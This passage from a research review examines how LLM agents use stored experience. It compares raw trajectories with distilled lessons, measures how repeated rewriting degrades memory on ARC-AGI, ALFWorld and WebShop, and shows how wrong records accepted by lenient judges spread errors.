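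On AppWorld, the results for logs and distilled memories are much closer. The logs raised the average over the four models from 50.0% to 55.3%, while the distilled memories averaged between 48.0% and 51.8%. A distilled memory had the best score for two of the four models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% using ACE with ground truth, three points higher than with any set of logs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% using ACE without it, four points higher. With 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be chance. Haiku also scored 14 points lower when ACE had the ground truth than when it did not, which is hard to explain without the large variation between playbooks that Pham and colleagues found.

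The same pattern appeared on WebShop, where Agent Workflow Memory was the only distilled memory with a meaningful result. GPT-5.4-mini earned an average reward of 47 out of 100 with all the logs, 23 with workflows and 18 without memory. GPT-5-mini earned slightly more with workflows (59) than with all the logs (53), but it earned 63 with a sample of 32 logs. With ACE or Dynamic Cheatsheet, the agent scored close to zero, well below the same model without memory. That suggests these memories stopped the agent from completing purchases, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they preserved experience.

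These results are weaker evidence for raw trajectories than they first appear, because language models had already rewritten the logs. On AppWorld, each log is a prose summary of an attempt, written by Qwen3.5-27B. On ALFWorld and WebShop, GPT-5.4 turned each attempt into a description of the situation, a cleaned-up trajectory and a set of "strategic guidelines", which are lessons in the ordinary sense. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether to keep a separate record of each attempt or merge many attempts into shared advice. The methods also did not always receive the same input. For those that need flawless examples, the researchers replayed AppWorld's reference solutions to the same 140 tasks.

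The puzzle tests come closer to isolating the effect of distillation. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles without memory. It solved 76.6% when its prompt contained earlier puzzles with the code that solved them, and 70.4% when the records were in ordinary language instead, which kept about five-sixths of the gain. It solved 70.0% with lessons from a curator that could only add entries and could not see its earlier ones. Most of the drop from 76.6% to 70.0% may therefore have come from turning code into words. Scores fell much further when the curator could rewrite its old entries, which the next section covers.

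ACE outperformed demonstrations in its original AppWorld test, which suggests the opposite. But the agent in that test had complete demonstrations in its prompt, while these agents had condensed ones.

### Lessons that keep the steps

Shen and colleagues, who call distilled experience "decocted", provide the strongest evidence for distillation. Their agent ran on Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, and tried each training problem four times. From the problems on which at least one attempt earned some reward, they built two memories. One stored a successful attempt at each problem, and the other stored a lesson the model wrote from all four attempts. For a new task, the agent read the entries for the most similar past problems, eight in mathematics and four in the other tests.

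Lessons gave better results than full attempts on WebShop and SWE-bench Verified. Full attempts were slightly better on contest mathematics, and either kind of memory clearly beat none. The agent also needed fewer input tokens to reach a given score with lessons. Adding more full attempts to the prompt could lower the score, but longer prompts were less of a problem with lessons. A second model, GPT-OSS-20B, also did better with lessons on WebShop.

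The researchers attribute the difference to what the records contain. A record of a shopping or debugging session is full of page text and program output that will never matter again. A mathematical solution is mostly reasoning, and a summary may drop a step that the model needs. Tu and colleagues gave the same explanation for their AIME 2025 result.

The lessons drew on four attempts, including failures, while the other memory kept only one success. The curator could compare attempts, which gave it a better chance of working out which actions mattered. Some of the improvement on WebShop and SWE-bench may therefore come from the extra evidence rather than the shorter format.

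These findings and Zhang and colleagues' are less contradictory than they seem, because the lessons that did well on WebShop and SWE-bench resemble the logs that did well on ALFWorld. Each lesson or log condenses a single task, keeps the sequence of actions, and stays separate from the others. Unedited trajectories did worse in one study, and merged advice did worse in the other. So the evidence favours cutting noise within a task much more than merging experience across tasks.

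Shen and colleagues also reduced the number of lessons without rewriting any. They grouped lessons with similar embeddings and kept only the one nearest the centre of each group. The agent did best with a medium-sized memory, even though the retrieved lessons became more similar to the task as the memory grew. The likely reason is that a large memory contains many near-duplicates, so the four or eight closest lessons may all give the same advice. The researchers scored each set of retrieved lessons as

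Q = (average similarity to the task) − λ × (average similarity among the lessons)

and compared the score with how much the lessons improved the agent's results. The relationship was strongest with λ at about 0.6, which supports the idea that variety helps. But the correlation was only 0.25, so this score explains about 6% of the variation between problems.

Their concept tree is a way to get this variety without deleting anything. For each lesson, the model writes three lines giving the topic, problem type and technique. The software embeds these descriptions and sorts them into broad topics, then narrower groups. On WebShop, 1,135 records formed 8 topics and 44 groups. For a new task, the software takes the five closest groups, pools up to 300 of their lessons and has the model choose the useful ones. The tree improved results on WebShop and SWE-bench but made no clear difference in mathematics.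 The ordinary lesson memory selected lessons by similarity alone, so some of the benefit could come from having the model choose lessons rather than from the tree.

### How much of the effect depends on the content

Shen and colleagues also asked why memory makes an agent's work shorter. They start from entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's output is. Let H be the entropy of the output for a task without memory and I the amount by which a given memory reduces it. If each token of output carries at least h units of uncertainty on average, then

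expected length ≤ (H − I) ÷ h

A memory that settles more choices in advance therefore lowers the limit on how long the model's answer should be. On the mathematics problems, total entropy and answer length had a correlation of 0.91, which is not very surprising because total entropy is a sum over tokens and tends to grow with their number.

Lessons retrieved for the problem reduced entropy by 172 units on average, while lessons picked at random reduced it by 97. The retrieved lessons reduced it more on 76% of problems, so their content matters. But random lessons still achieved more than half as large a reduction, perhaps because any worked strategy leads the model to answer in a more direct style. A wrong lesson can also make a model more certain, so lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

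### Retrieving past attempts and discarding the unhelpful ones

Wei and colleagues compared several memories on the same streams of interactive tasks, drawn from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a navigation game called BabyAI and a set of formal planning problems. Their simplest system, ExpRAG, retrieves up to four similar past attempts, each with its goal, actions and outcome. ExpRecent uses recent attempts. ReMem adds two options at every step, so that the agent can reason before it acts or discard retrieved attempts that look unhelpful. These are the average success rates over the four environments:

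| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| History baseline | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action | 32% | 22% | 57% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30% | 34% | 49% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, two variants | 29–30% | 35–37% | 49–50% |
| ExpRecent | 39% | 49% | 58% |
| ExpRAG | 46% | 43% | 63% |
| ReMem | 50% | 50% | 78% |

The two distilled memories did no better than the history baseline, against which ReMem's gains were measured, while showing the agent past attempts raised success by 7 to 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with recent attempts than with similar ones. The results for Dynamic Cheatsheet deserve some caution because it was designed for exam questions and puzzles.

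Wei and colleagues present ReMem as a memory that the agent refines as it works. In the prompt for interactive tasks, the agent does this by naming the retrieved attempts to remove, and it doesn't write a cheatsheet or a general lesson. ReMem's lead over ExpRAG is therefore evidence for filtering trajectories when the agent uses them, not for distilling them. Some of the lead may also come from the option to reason. Reasoning without any stored attempts raised Claude's average from 49% to 57%, though it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

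Filtering mattered more when the store also held failed attempts. On ScienceWorld, Claude's success rate with ExpRAG fell from 46% to 27% once failures were included, while with ReMem it rose from 62% to 69%. On ALFWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 59% to 25% with ExpRAG and from 66% to 57% with ReMem. Both systems' prompts label each attempt as a success or a failure, but the labels alone didn't stop the models from using the failures poorly.

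ReMem's improvement was larger on data sets whose tasks resembled one another, with a correlation between improvement and similarity of 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude. These correlations cover only a handful of data sets, but they fit the earlier finding that past attempts help most when the store contains tasks of the same type. With ExpRAG, Claude averaged 57% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld when the tasks went from easy to hard and 69% when they went from hard to easy. Solutions to hard tasks may contain the steps for easy ones, but not the reverse.

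### Emptying, shuffling and replacing what the agent reads

Average scores can't show whether an agent used the content of its memory. Zhao and colleagues tested this by damaging the memory and checking whether success rates changed. They treated trajectories in three ways:

- **Empty:** they removed the examples but kept the heading that introduces them.
- **Shuffle:** they put the steps of each example in random order.
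- **Irrelevant:** they substituted examples from unrelated tasks.

The researchers also emptied the lessons or replaced them with irrelevant ones, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles." They applied two more treatments only to lessons, replacing the text with strings of symbols (filler) and disrupting its wording (corruption).

The tests covered four systems. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet use both past attempts and lessons, and ReasoningBank shows the agent only lessons. G-Memory, a memory for teams of agents, keeps lessons along with two sets of trajectories, one collected in advance and one from the team's own work. Some of the results, in percent, were:

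| System, model and test | Memory intact | Trajectories damaged | Lessons damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B, ALFWorld | 78.4 | 47.8 (irrelevant) | 77.6 (filler) |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2, ALFWorld | 75.4 | 47.0 (shuffled) | Small, inconsistent changes |
| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6, HotpotQA | 53 | Larger changes | 47 to 56 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63 to 65 | 63 to 65 |
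| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 48 | 43 to 47 | 44 to 47 |

In household and shopping tasks, damaging the trajectories usually reduced performance substantially, while damaging the lessons had little or no effect. Larger models showed the same pattern. Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters all responded weakly to changes in the lessons, even though a larger model should have had better ones, since ExpeL uses the same model to write and read them. Neither kind of damage made much difference on the question sets in the last two rows of the table, which require several facts.

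With Dynamic Cheatsheet and GPT-4o, damaging past attempts also reduced scores on most tests, while damaging the lessons often had a negligible effect. On graduate-level science and engineering questions, both kinds of damage had about the same effect. This system separates the two effects less cleanly than the others do. In its retrieval variant, only the curator, which writes the lessons, reads past attempts, so damaging the attempts may have lowered scores by making the lessons worse.

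ReasoningBank's result is the most surprising, because its agent had only lessons and no trajectories to fall back on. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing them with corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols did almost no harm, and sometimes raised success slightly. Results were similar for Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models. So part of ReasoningBank's benefit seems to come from having a block of advice in the prompt, whatever it contains. This is possibly because ReasoningBank requires the agent to consider at each step whether to use each lesson, which could make it more careful even when the lessons are nonsense. A baseline with the same instructions and no lessons would test this.

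### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak response to lessons.

They first suggest that many lessons are too vague or too poorly matched to the task to help. To test this, they examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures by apparent cause. In the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash was distracted from the request in 45% of these failures, relied on a wrong assumption in 32% and drew a conclusion too soon in 23%. With the two Qwen3 models, distraction accounted for between 61% and 87% of the failures on each site.

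Their second explanation is that models give lessons little weight when they process a prompt. They estimated the influence of each part of the prompt from gradients, which measure how much a small change in a token's embedding would change the model's loss:

influence of a segment = average of ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖ over its tokens

Here L is the loss on the model's output and eᵢ is the embedding of token i. In ExpeL with Qwen3 models, lessons had low influence in every layer, trajectories had moderate influence, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. These results are only suggestive, because averaging over tokens can hide the influence of a single decisive sentence in a long list of advice. The measure also shows sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a lesson.

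Their third explanation is that some tasks need no memory. A model that already knows the facts behind a question gains little from a record of how it answered another one. This accounts well for the question-answering results, where damaged trajectories also did little harm, but it does not explain ALFWorld, where trajectories mattered a great deal and lessons did not.

A simpler factor is that damaging the lessons can only remove whatever benefit they provided. In the original ExpeL tests on ALFWorld, adding lessons to retrieved successful trajectories raised the success rate by only four points, so replacing the lessons with symbols should lower it by about four points, whether or not the agent reads them closely. With 100 questions, the HotpotQA test had a standard error of about five points, so it could easily miss an effect of that size.

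### When agents do follow a lesson

The finding that agents mostly ignore the content of lessons is hard to reconcile with cases in which a lesson led an agent to fail. Zhang and colleagues describe a puzzle that required GPT-5.4 to keep the largest object in a grid and erase the rest. Without memory, it wrote a correct program that passed all ten test grids. Its memory contained a strategy for a different family of puzzles, which was to keep the objects whose shape occurs most often. When the prompt included this strategy, GPT-5.4 turned it into code almost step by step, and the program passed only two of the ten grids. The program did everything else as before, but its rule for choosing objects now matched the lesson.

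The same researchers found similar evidence in shopping tasks. Removing a single workflow from a WebShop memory raised the success rate, because the workflow had made the agent keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying something. Pham and colleagues' rule about always giving an answer also changed what agents did on a large share of AppWorld tasks. When an optimised prompt told GPT-5.4 to treat a badly degraded memory as a tentative hint and ignore it in case of conflict, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%, which shows that the lessons had been influencing the model.

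Zhao and colleagues report such failures themselves, though their individual cases are weaker evidence. In one, a shopper asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. One stored item was advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent cited this advice, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the details of another cancelled order and correctly answered $365.42. The lesson clearly influenced the decision not to check, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose different orders in the two runs. In another case, the agent reported a cancelled order as the latest one being processed, but none of the reasoning quoted from that run mentions a lesson. Blaming a lesson for a single failed run is another form of the credit problem. A fair count would need repeated runs with and without the lessons.

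Even so, the puzzle case and the removed workflow are convincing enough that the two sets of findings need reconciling. One likely explanation is that the damaged lessons were obviously useless, since a string of symbols or a remark about literary genres gives an agent nothing to follow. In the published example of corruption, visible error tags replace a few words, and most of the advice remains readable. These tests show whether an agent needs the content of its lessons, but not what it would do with a lesson that is fluent, specific and wrong, like the one in the puzzle case.

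Average success rates may also hide changes on individual tasks. Lessons could help an agent solve five tasks it would otherwise fail, but make it fail five it would otherwise solve. Replacing the lessons with symbols would then leave the total unchanged, so the lessons would appear to have no influence even though they changed ten outcomes. In the sample of WebArena failures, the agent failed some tasks with ReasoningBank's lessons that it had solved without them, but the sample doesn't show how many of these failures were due to chance.

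The kind of lesson probably matters too. ExpeL's example lessons advise the agent to verify a name or refine a search, which a capable model would often do anyway. The strategy in the puzzle case was a procedure the model could translate directly into code. A similarly specific lesson helped in the Game of 24, where GPT-4o's success depended on the working program in its cheatsheet. If this explanation is right, lessons specific enough to act on have the most potential both to help and to harm.

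A more direct test would replace a good lesson with an equally specific false one, such as advice to cool an object when the task requires heating it. Running each task repeatedly could then show how often the agent follows the false advice and how often it detects that the advice conflicts with its observations.

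## How repeated rewriting makes a memory worse

A curator that revises its memory after every task works from text it wrote earlier. If one rewrite drops a detail, the next starts without it, and the curator can't restore it unless the original trajectory is still available. Small losses therefore build up, a process known as drift. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability *p*, independently of the other rewrites, the chance that the detail survives *n* of them is

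P(survives) = pⁿ

If each rewrite keeps 98% of the remaining details (*p* = 0.98), half are gone after about 34 rewrites and only 13% remain after 100. Small changes in *p* make a large difference. After 100 rewrites, 37% of the details remain if *p* is 0.99, but fewer than 1% remain if it is 0.95.

This toy model doesn't account for new tasks bringing back lost details, details that aren't worth keeping, or the loss of many details at once, as in context collapse. Some details are also more likely to vanish than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that each rewrite is newly generated text, so it tends towards what a typical lesson would contain. Specific facts, such as which colour or receptacle mattered, are harder to predict from the rest of the text and so tend to drop out first.

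The toy model also covers only losses, but a real rewrite can add errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that repeated consolidation increasingly changed the timing of events, or whether they were planned, uncertain or real. In one memory, a person's plan to build an academy became a statement that they were already building it.

Measured losses can be much higher than 2% per rewrite. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 unusual project requirements spread through a long conversation, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. After three rounds of summarising, 46% of them survived, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.77. The model replaced the missing requirements with ordinary defaults without expressing any doubt. Editing also damages text. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), even the strongest models tested corrupted an average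 of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long series of edits. Neither test involved lessons for an agent, so the rates for those may differ.

Lessons drift in a similar way, though. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini a single ARC-AGI task, which was to recolour the largest object, and had it rewrite its memory 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size" as an example of what to compute. The last version referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute" without indicating that the attribute was size.

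The same happened to the top insight in an ExpeL memory. It began as advice on how to examine one object using another. After 200 rounds, it had become "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which doesn't help the agent choose an action. Meanwhile, its vote count rose from 28 to 99 because each edit added a vote, even when it replaced the content.

Losing detail can also be useful. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an ALFWorld lesson about a desk lamp through repeated consolidation. As tasks with different objects added support for the lesson, it eventually no longer listed the objects but kept the usable advice. Details of a routine task with a remote control also faded from the same memory. This is how consolidation should work, but the example comes from a single run.

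### Scores that rise and then fall

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such losses affect performance by scoring agents repeatedly as their memories grew. In ScienceWorld, the score rose for about the first 20 updates, then declined through update 100 and ended below the no-memory baseline. On WebShop, with Agent Workflow Memory, the score fell from 0.64 after 8 examples to 0.20 after 128, which matched the score without memory.

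The WebShop result may have little to do with drift. In a related run with the same method, most of the early workflows kept their exact wording while the curator added new ones. Removing the page-turning workflow mentioned earlier doubled GPT-5.4-mini's full successes from 7 to 14 out of 50. A single bad entry can therefore cause a large drop without any rewriting.

An ALFWorld run gives clearer evidence of drift. GPT-5.4 first condensed 768 records into ten lessons in one step. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times, reading six more records each time. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test chores with the original ten lessons, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory. Two smaller Qwen models peaked at 35 after 20 rewrites and ended at 15 and 16, compared with 15 without memory.

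By the end, 21 of the 38 entries included an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp, which matters for only one of the six types of chore. The memory no longer included the useful tip that the agent can cool or clean an object while holding it, without first putting it in the fridge or sink.

Sometimes the damage is harder to see in the text. GPT-5.4-mini revised one ScienceWorld memory over 20 rounds, and the last version still read like sensible advice, such as to test a material in a circuit before sorting it. Yet the average test score fell from 7.45 after the first round to −8.66 after the last.

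### Forgetting how to solve the same puzzles

The best-known result involves 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. Zhang and colleagues gave the curator correct solutions to those puzzles and had it update the memory over ten rounds. With that memory, GPT-5.4 solved only ten of the 19, or 52.6%. They describe this both as failing 54% of the puzzles and as dropping to 54%, but neither description matches the count.

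The starting score of 100% is probably too high. The researchers later widened the set to the 33 puzzles used earlier to illustrate regression. GPT-5.4 had solved each of these in at least half of ten runs without memory, and its average across them was 58.5%. If it had solved the original 19 every time, that average would have been at least 79%, so it must have sometimes failed on some of the 19.

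The wider set allows a fairer comparison, with ten runs for each row:

| Memory | Average solved per run | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average score fell by 20 points over ten rounds. Scores typically varied by about five points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is smaller than the headline suggests.

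After one round, the average had hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory seems to have made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

### Stronger models managing their own memory

A better curator might avoid these problems, so the researchers also let four newer models manage their own memories. The models worked in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, at their highest reasoning settings, and could inspect, revise or delete anything. The table shows how many of 50 ARC-AGI puzzles each one solved:

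| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 (step 32) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 (step 64) | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 (step 64) | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 (step 128) | 9 |

All four models solved fewer puzzles at the end than at their peak. By the end, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved five fewer than they had without memory, and only Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its improvement. Even at its peak, GPT-5.5 solved at most one more puzzle with memory than without it.

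Comparing the final score with the best one exaggerates the decline, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. If a memory's quality never changed, the best of eight scores would still beat the last by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. The standard deviation in the repeated puzzle tests was mostly between three and five points, so chance alone could produce a drop of four to seven points. GLM 5.2's 22-point drop is much larger than that, but GPT-5.5's 12-point drop and Claude Sonnet 5's 10-point drop are less certain to reflect a real decline.

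A wider comparison covered seven memory systems, including ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Mem0. With GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, each system's final score was 6 to 50 points below its peak, and ACE had the largest drop. With Claude Sonnet 5, the drops were 4 to 20 points on AppWorld and at most 8 on WebShop. Many of the smaller drops could be noise.

### Testing other explanations

Zhang and colleagues gave the curator the same records on three schedules: one task family at a time, all at once, or in a stream, with the curator updating the memory as it went. Grouping by family worked best and streaming worked worst, so the experiences themselves don't seem to be the problem.

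On the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 18 with a memory written in one pass and 10 with one written from a stream, using the same prompts. Over ten repeats, it solved an average of 70.0% and 55.8%, respectively. This gap is smaller than in the original run but still well beyond chance. The one-pass memory may also have done some harm, since the model had originally solved all 19 puzzles.

Updating less often helped too. The researchers forced the curator to update after every 1, 8 or 32 examples and tested the results on a broader set of ARC-AGI puzzles, of which GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory. These are averages over ten runs:

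| Examples per update | After 100 examples | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| 8 | 38.4% | 52.6% | 47.8% |
| 32 | 56.2% | 50.4% | 59.0% |

With 32 examples per update, the curator rewrote the memory only about a dozen times, and the final score was slightly higher than the score after 100 examples. This fits the idea that each rewrite does some damage. But larger batches also let the curator compare more examples before deciding what they have in common, so having fewer rewrites may not be the only reason the score did not fall.

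Another possibility is that a growing memory makes the prompt too long. The researchers tested this by filling the prompt with unrelated puzzles. Between about 99,000 and 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 28.2% to 24.6% and GPT-5.5's from 44.2% to 42.0%, but neither drop was statistically significant.

This doesn't rule out an effect from the first 99,000 tokens, since GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without padding in the main experiment. Full records of solved puzzles are stronger evidence against prompt length as the explanation, because they take up more room than lessons yet raised accuracy to 76.6%.

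Even with the optimised prompt's instruction to distrust its memory, GPT-5.4 recovered only part of the loss. The prompt changed how the model used a memory that was already damaged, so this result doesn't show whether better instructions for the curator would have prevented the damage.

### Three ways that lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three problems: grouping the wrong tasks together, losing the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fitting a lesson too closely to a few examples.

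The ARC-AGI stream mixes six families of puzzles, each with its own rule for choosing objects. When the curator had to consolidate at every step, it often merged examples from different families. One lesson from puzzles about keeping the objects inside a frame also included instructions to look for an object of the same shape outside the frame and mark the centre of its match. The shape comparison and the marking resembled rules from two other families, and no family used the combination.

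In another run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended with a single lesson, to keep the objects inside the largest frame and hollow them out. It then tried a puzzle that only required erasing everything of one colour. Its program passed all ten test grids when it had no memory, but passed none when it had the lesson, because it looked for a frame and removed everything outside it.

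Repeated rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so that a narrow lesson looks like a general one. A lesson in a ScienceWorld memory suggested using a lighter, another fire source or an oven to change the state of a substance. This can be good advice for melting or boiling, but not for freezing.

In a test of this effect, two versions of an agent worked through 15 ScienceWorld tasks. One built a fresh memory for each task, while the other consolidated experience from all the tasks so far. The cumulative version finished 203 points behind. This appears to be a running total, in which case the difference would average about 14 points per task.

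A model acting as judge labeled lessons overgeneral about five times as often in the cumulative version as in the fresh version, and useless about 20 times as often. Those labels are debatable, since the judge classed advice to put a substance in an oven and wait as useless, although it names a specific action. The fresh version also received only lessons about the current task, so the gap reflects irrelevant advice as well as damage from rewriting.

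In a test on household chores, researchers built an agent's memory only from chores that involved moving an object, then tested the agent on chores that also required cleaning it. The more times the curator had consolidated the memory, the more the memory interfered with the cleaning chores. For example, an agent asked to clean an apple and put it in the fridge might put it away without cleaning it.

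Repeated rewriting can make lessons too narrow as well as too broad, so that they overfit the tasks they came from. When the curator repeatedly received puzzles from only one family, GPT-5.4 still solved exact repeats but did much worse on small variations. In ALFWorld, ACE produced a lesson to finish a task by taking a vase from a desk, which is useless if the object is a CD on a shelf.

### Which part of an update does the damage?

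An update can lose information in at least three ways. The curator may leave something out when it first turns an attempt into a lesson, its earlier lessons may influence how it interprets new examples, and it may damage old lessons by editing them. To separate these, the researchers used the same stream of ARC-AGI puzzles but restricted what the curator could see and change. It had to update after every example. These are the scores after 400 examples:

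| Type of update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Curator sees and can edit earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Curator sees earlier lessons but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Curator sees earlier lessons and can add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Curator can only add lessons and cannot see earlier ones | 70.0% |
| No curator, solved examples kept as they are | 76.6% |

Forbidding in-place edits to lessons raises accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons as well raises it by another 20. On these figures, the influence of old lessons on new ones does much more damage than editing, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing in place is the most damaging single step. The gain from forbidding edits could even be chance, since the score with edits allowed had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over its ten runs.

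When the curator instead updates after every eight examples, forbidding edits raises the final score from 47.8% to 56.0%, but hiding earlier lessons slightly lowers the score at 200 examples, from 58.0% to 56.0%. Seeing old lessons can help a curator decide where new material belongs, but it also exposes the curator to old mistakes. Updating after every example gives the curator 400 chances to build on a mistake instead of 50, which may be why the harm outweighs the benefit in that case.

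Hiding the earlier lessons from the curator is also impractical, because it then can't avoid repeating them. With eight examples per update, the memory grew to nearly five times as many entries as when the curator's input included the earlier lessons, and it eventually overflowed the context window.

Allowing deletions is more promising. Compared with only adding lessons, it raised accuracy by 14 points with one example per update and by 10 points with eight. It also kept the memory smaller. The curator can still replace a bad lesson by deleting it and writing a new one, but the other lessons stay unchanged.

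As noted earlier, most of the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% may come from turning code into words.

### When agents can keep the original records

Most of these experiments required the curator to write or revise lessons at every update. In another version, the agent could keep a raw record, delete it or turn it into a lesson. It quickly reached the limit on raw records, whether that was 50 or 100, and kept few lessons. When it handled eight examples at a time, it consolidated only 18.5% of them. With 32 at a time, that rose to 46%, perhaps because the larger batches made related examples easier to identify.

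The raw records accounted for nearly all the benefit. At four points in the stream, the researchers tested the agent with only its lessons, only its records, or both. The agent never beat the no-memory baseline with lessons alone, and it did almost as well with records alone as with both.

Letting the agent decide when to consolidate may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues report that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. But in the ten repeated runs, agents with the choice scored 49.0% after 400 examples when they handled one example at a time, against 43.2% for forced consolidation. They scored lower than forced consolidation with eight at a time (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 at a time (55.4% against 59.0%). The doubled accuracy probably depends on the agent reading the records it has kept.

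### Would this happen in ordinary use?

The puzzle experiments are well controlled but narrow. A program generated the puzzles from six rules for selecting objects and seven ways of changing them, and most tests used 50 puzzles or fewer. Several experiments also reused the same examples many times. An agent doing real work would usually get new tasks, which could correct a bad lesson or restore a lost detail. It could also update its memory at the end of the day instead of after every task. But real work is probably more varied than these puzzles, which would make it harder to decide which experiences belong together.

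Longer tests don't always show a collapse. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) tested agents using Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4-mini on 5,000 crafting tasks. Three memories with size limits, including a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, showed no catastrophic decline with either model. The only memory that failed completely was one that kept growing and was put into the prompt in full. With GPT-5.4-mini, it failed when it outgrew the model's 272,000-token input limit. Each result comes from a single run with one order of tasks, so a gradual decline is still possible.

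Gupta and colleagues also looked for warning signs in 805 saved memories, apparently from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They tested whether entries become too similar to one another before performance drops, and found that average similarity gave no advance warning. Entries did become more similar to their nearest neighbours about 50 updates before the score passed its peak, but the number of entries changed just as early. For now, the safest way to detect a decline is probably to keep testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

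Rewriting a memory can also be better than leaving it alone. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent's final recall was 76% when it rewrote its text memory and 14% when it did not. Recall was 60% even when the researchers deliberately corrupted details at a rate of 40%. However, these tests measured whether the agent could recall information from its history, not whether it became better at a task.

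A memory can also get worse without rewriting anything. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a memory that only added lessons from successes and failures. Performance rose at first, then fell below the no-memory baseline, as it did in the rewriting experiments. They attribute the decline to flawed lessons that the agent retrieves repeatedly, along with duplicates and conflicting advice.

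Song and colleagues' system compares several attempts at a task before writing a lesson, then checks the lesson against similar ones already in memory. If lessons conflict, it states when each one applies. It replaces an old entry by deleting it and adding a new one instead of editing it in place. On WebArena, the system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.2% to 72.9%, while ReasoningBank, which never merges or deletes lessons, reached 64.4%. Both systems learned from several attempts at each task, but they also differed in how they judged attempts and chose lessons, so the way they update memory may explain only part of the difference.

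## How wrong memories get in and spread

Some memories are wrong from the start because the agent stored a failed attempt as a success. Agents in ordinary use rarely have an answer key, so a judge, often the same model that ran the agent, decides which attempts succeeded.

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and its judge accepts 90% of the right attempts and 30% of the wrong ones. The agent then stores 54 right records and 12 wrong ones, so 12 of 66, or 18%, are wrong. If the judge accepts only 10% of the wrong attempts, 4 of 58 records are wrong, or 7%. In general,

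share of wrong records = (1 − *a*)*f* ÷ [*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

where *a* is the agent's accuracy, *t* is the share of right attempts the judge accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong attempts it accepts.

The share of wrong records in memory depends on the agent's accuracy as well as the judge's. If the agent solved only 20 of the 100 tasks, the more lenient judge would accept 18 right records and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the memory would be wrong. A judge that works well enough on easy tasks can accept more wrong records than right ones on hard tasks, where the agent most needs help.

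### Agents copy what they retrieve

A wrong record does harm only if the agent follows it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network traffic. For each task, EHRAgent retrieves four past records, AgentDriver retrieves one, and CIC-IoT Agent retrieves three.

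The more closely a new input resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience following. They compared programs using a code plagiarism detector. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving tasks.

This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A control experiment with AgentDriver is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues let the agent retrieve the same records but replaced the paths it had stored with the correct ones. The agent performed better from the start under every storage policy, so errors in the records had been hurting its performance. When the agent stored everything, or relied on a lenient judge, the gap between the two versions widened over the run. In this process, called error propagation, a mistake in one record leads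 to a mistaken attempt, which the agent stores and later retrieves for other tasks.

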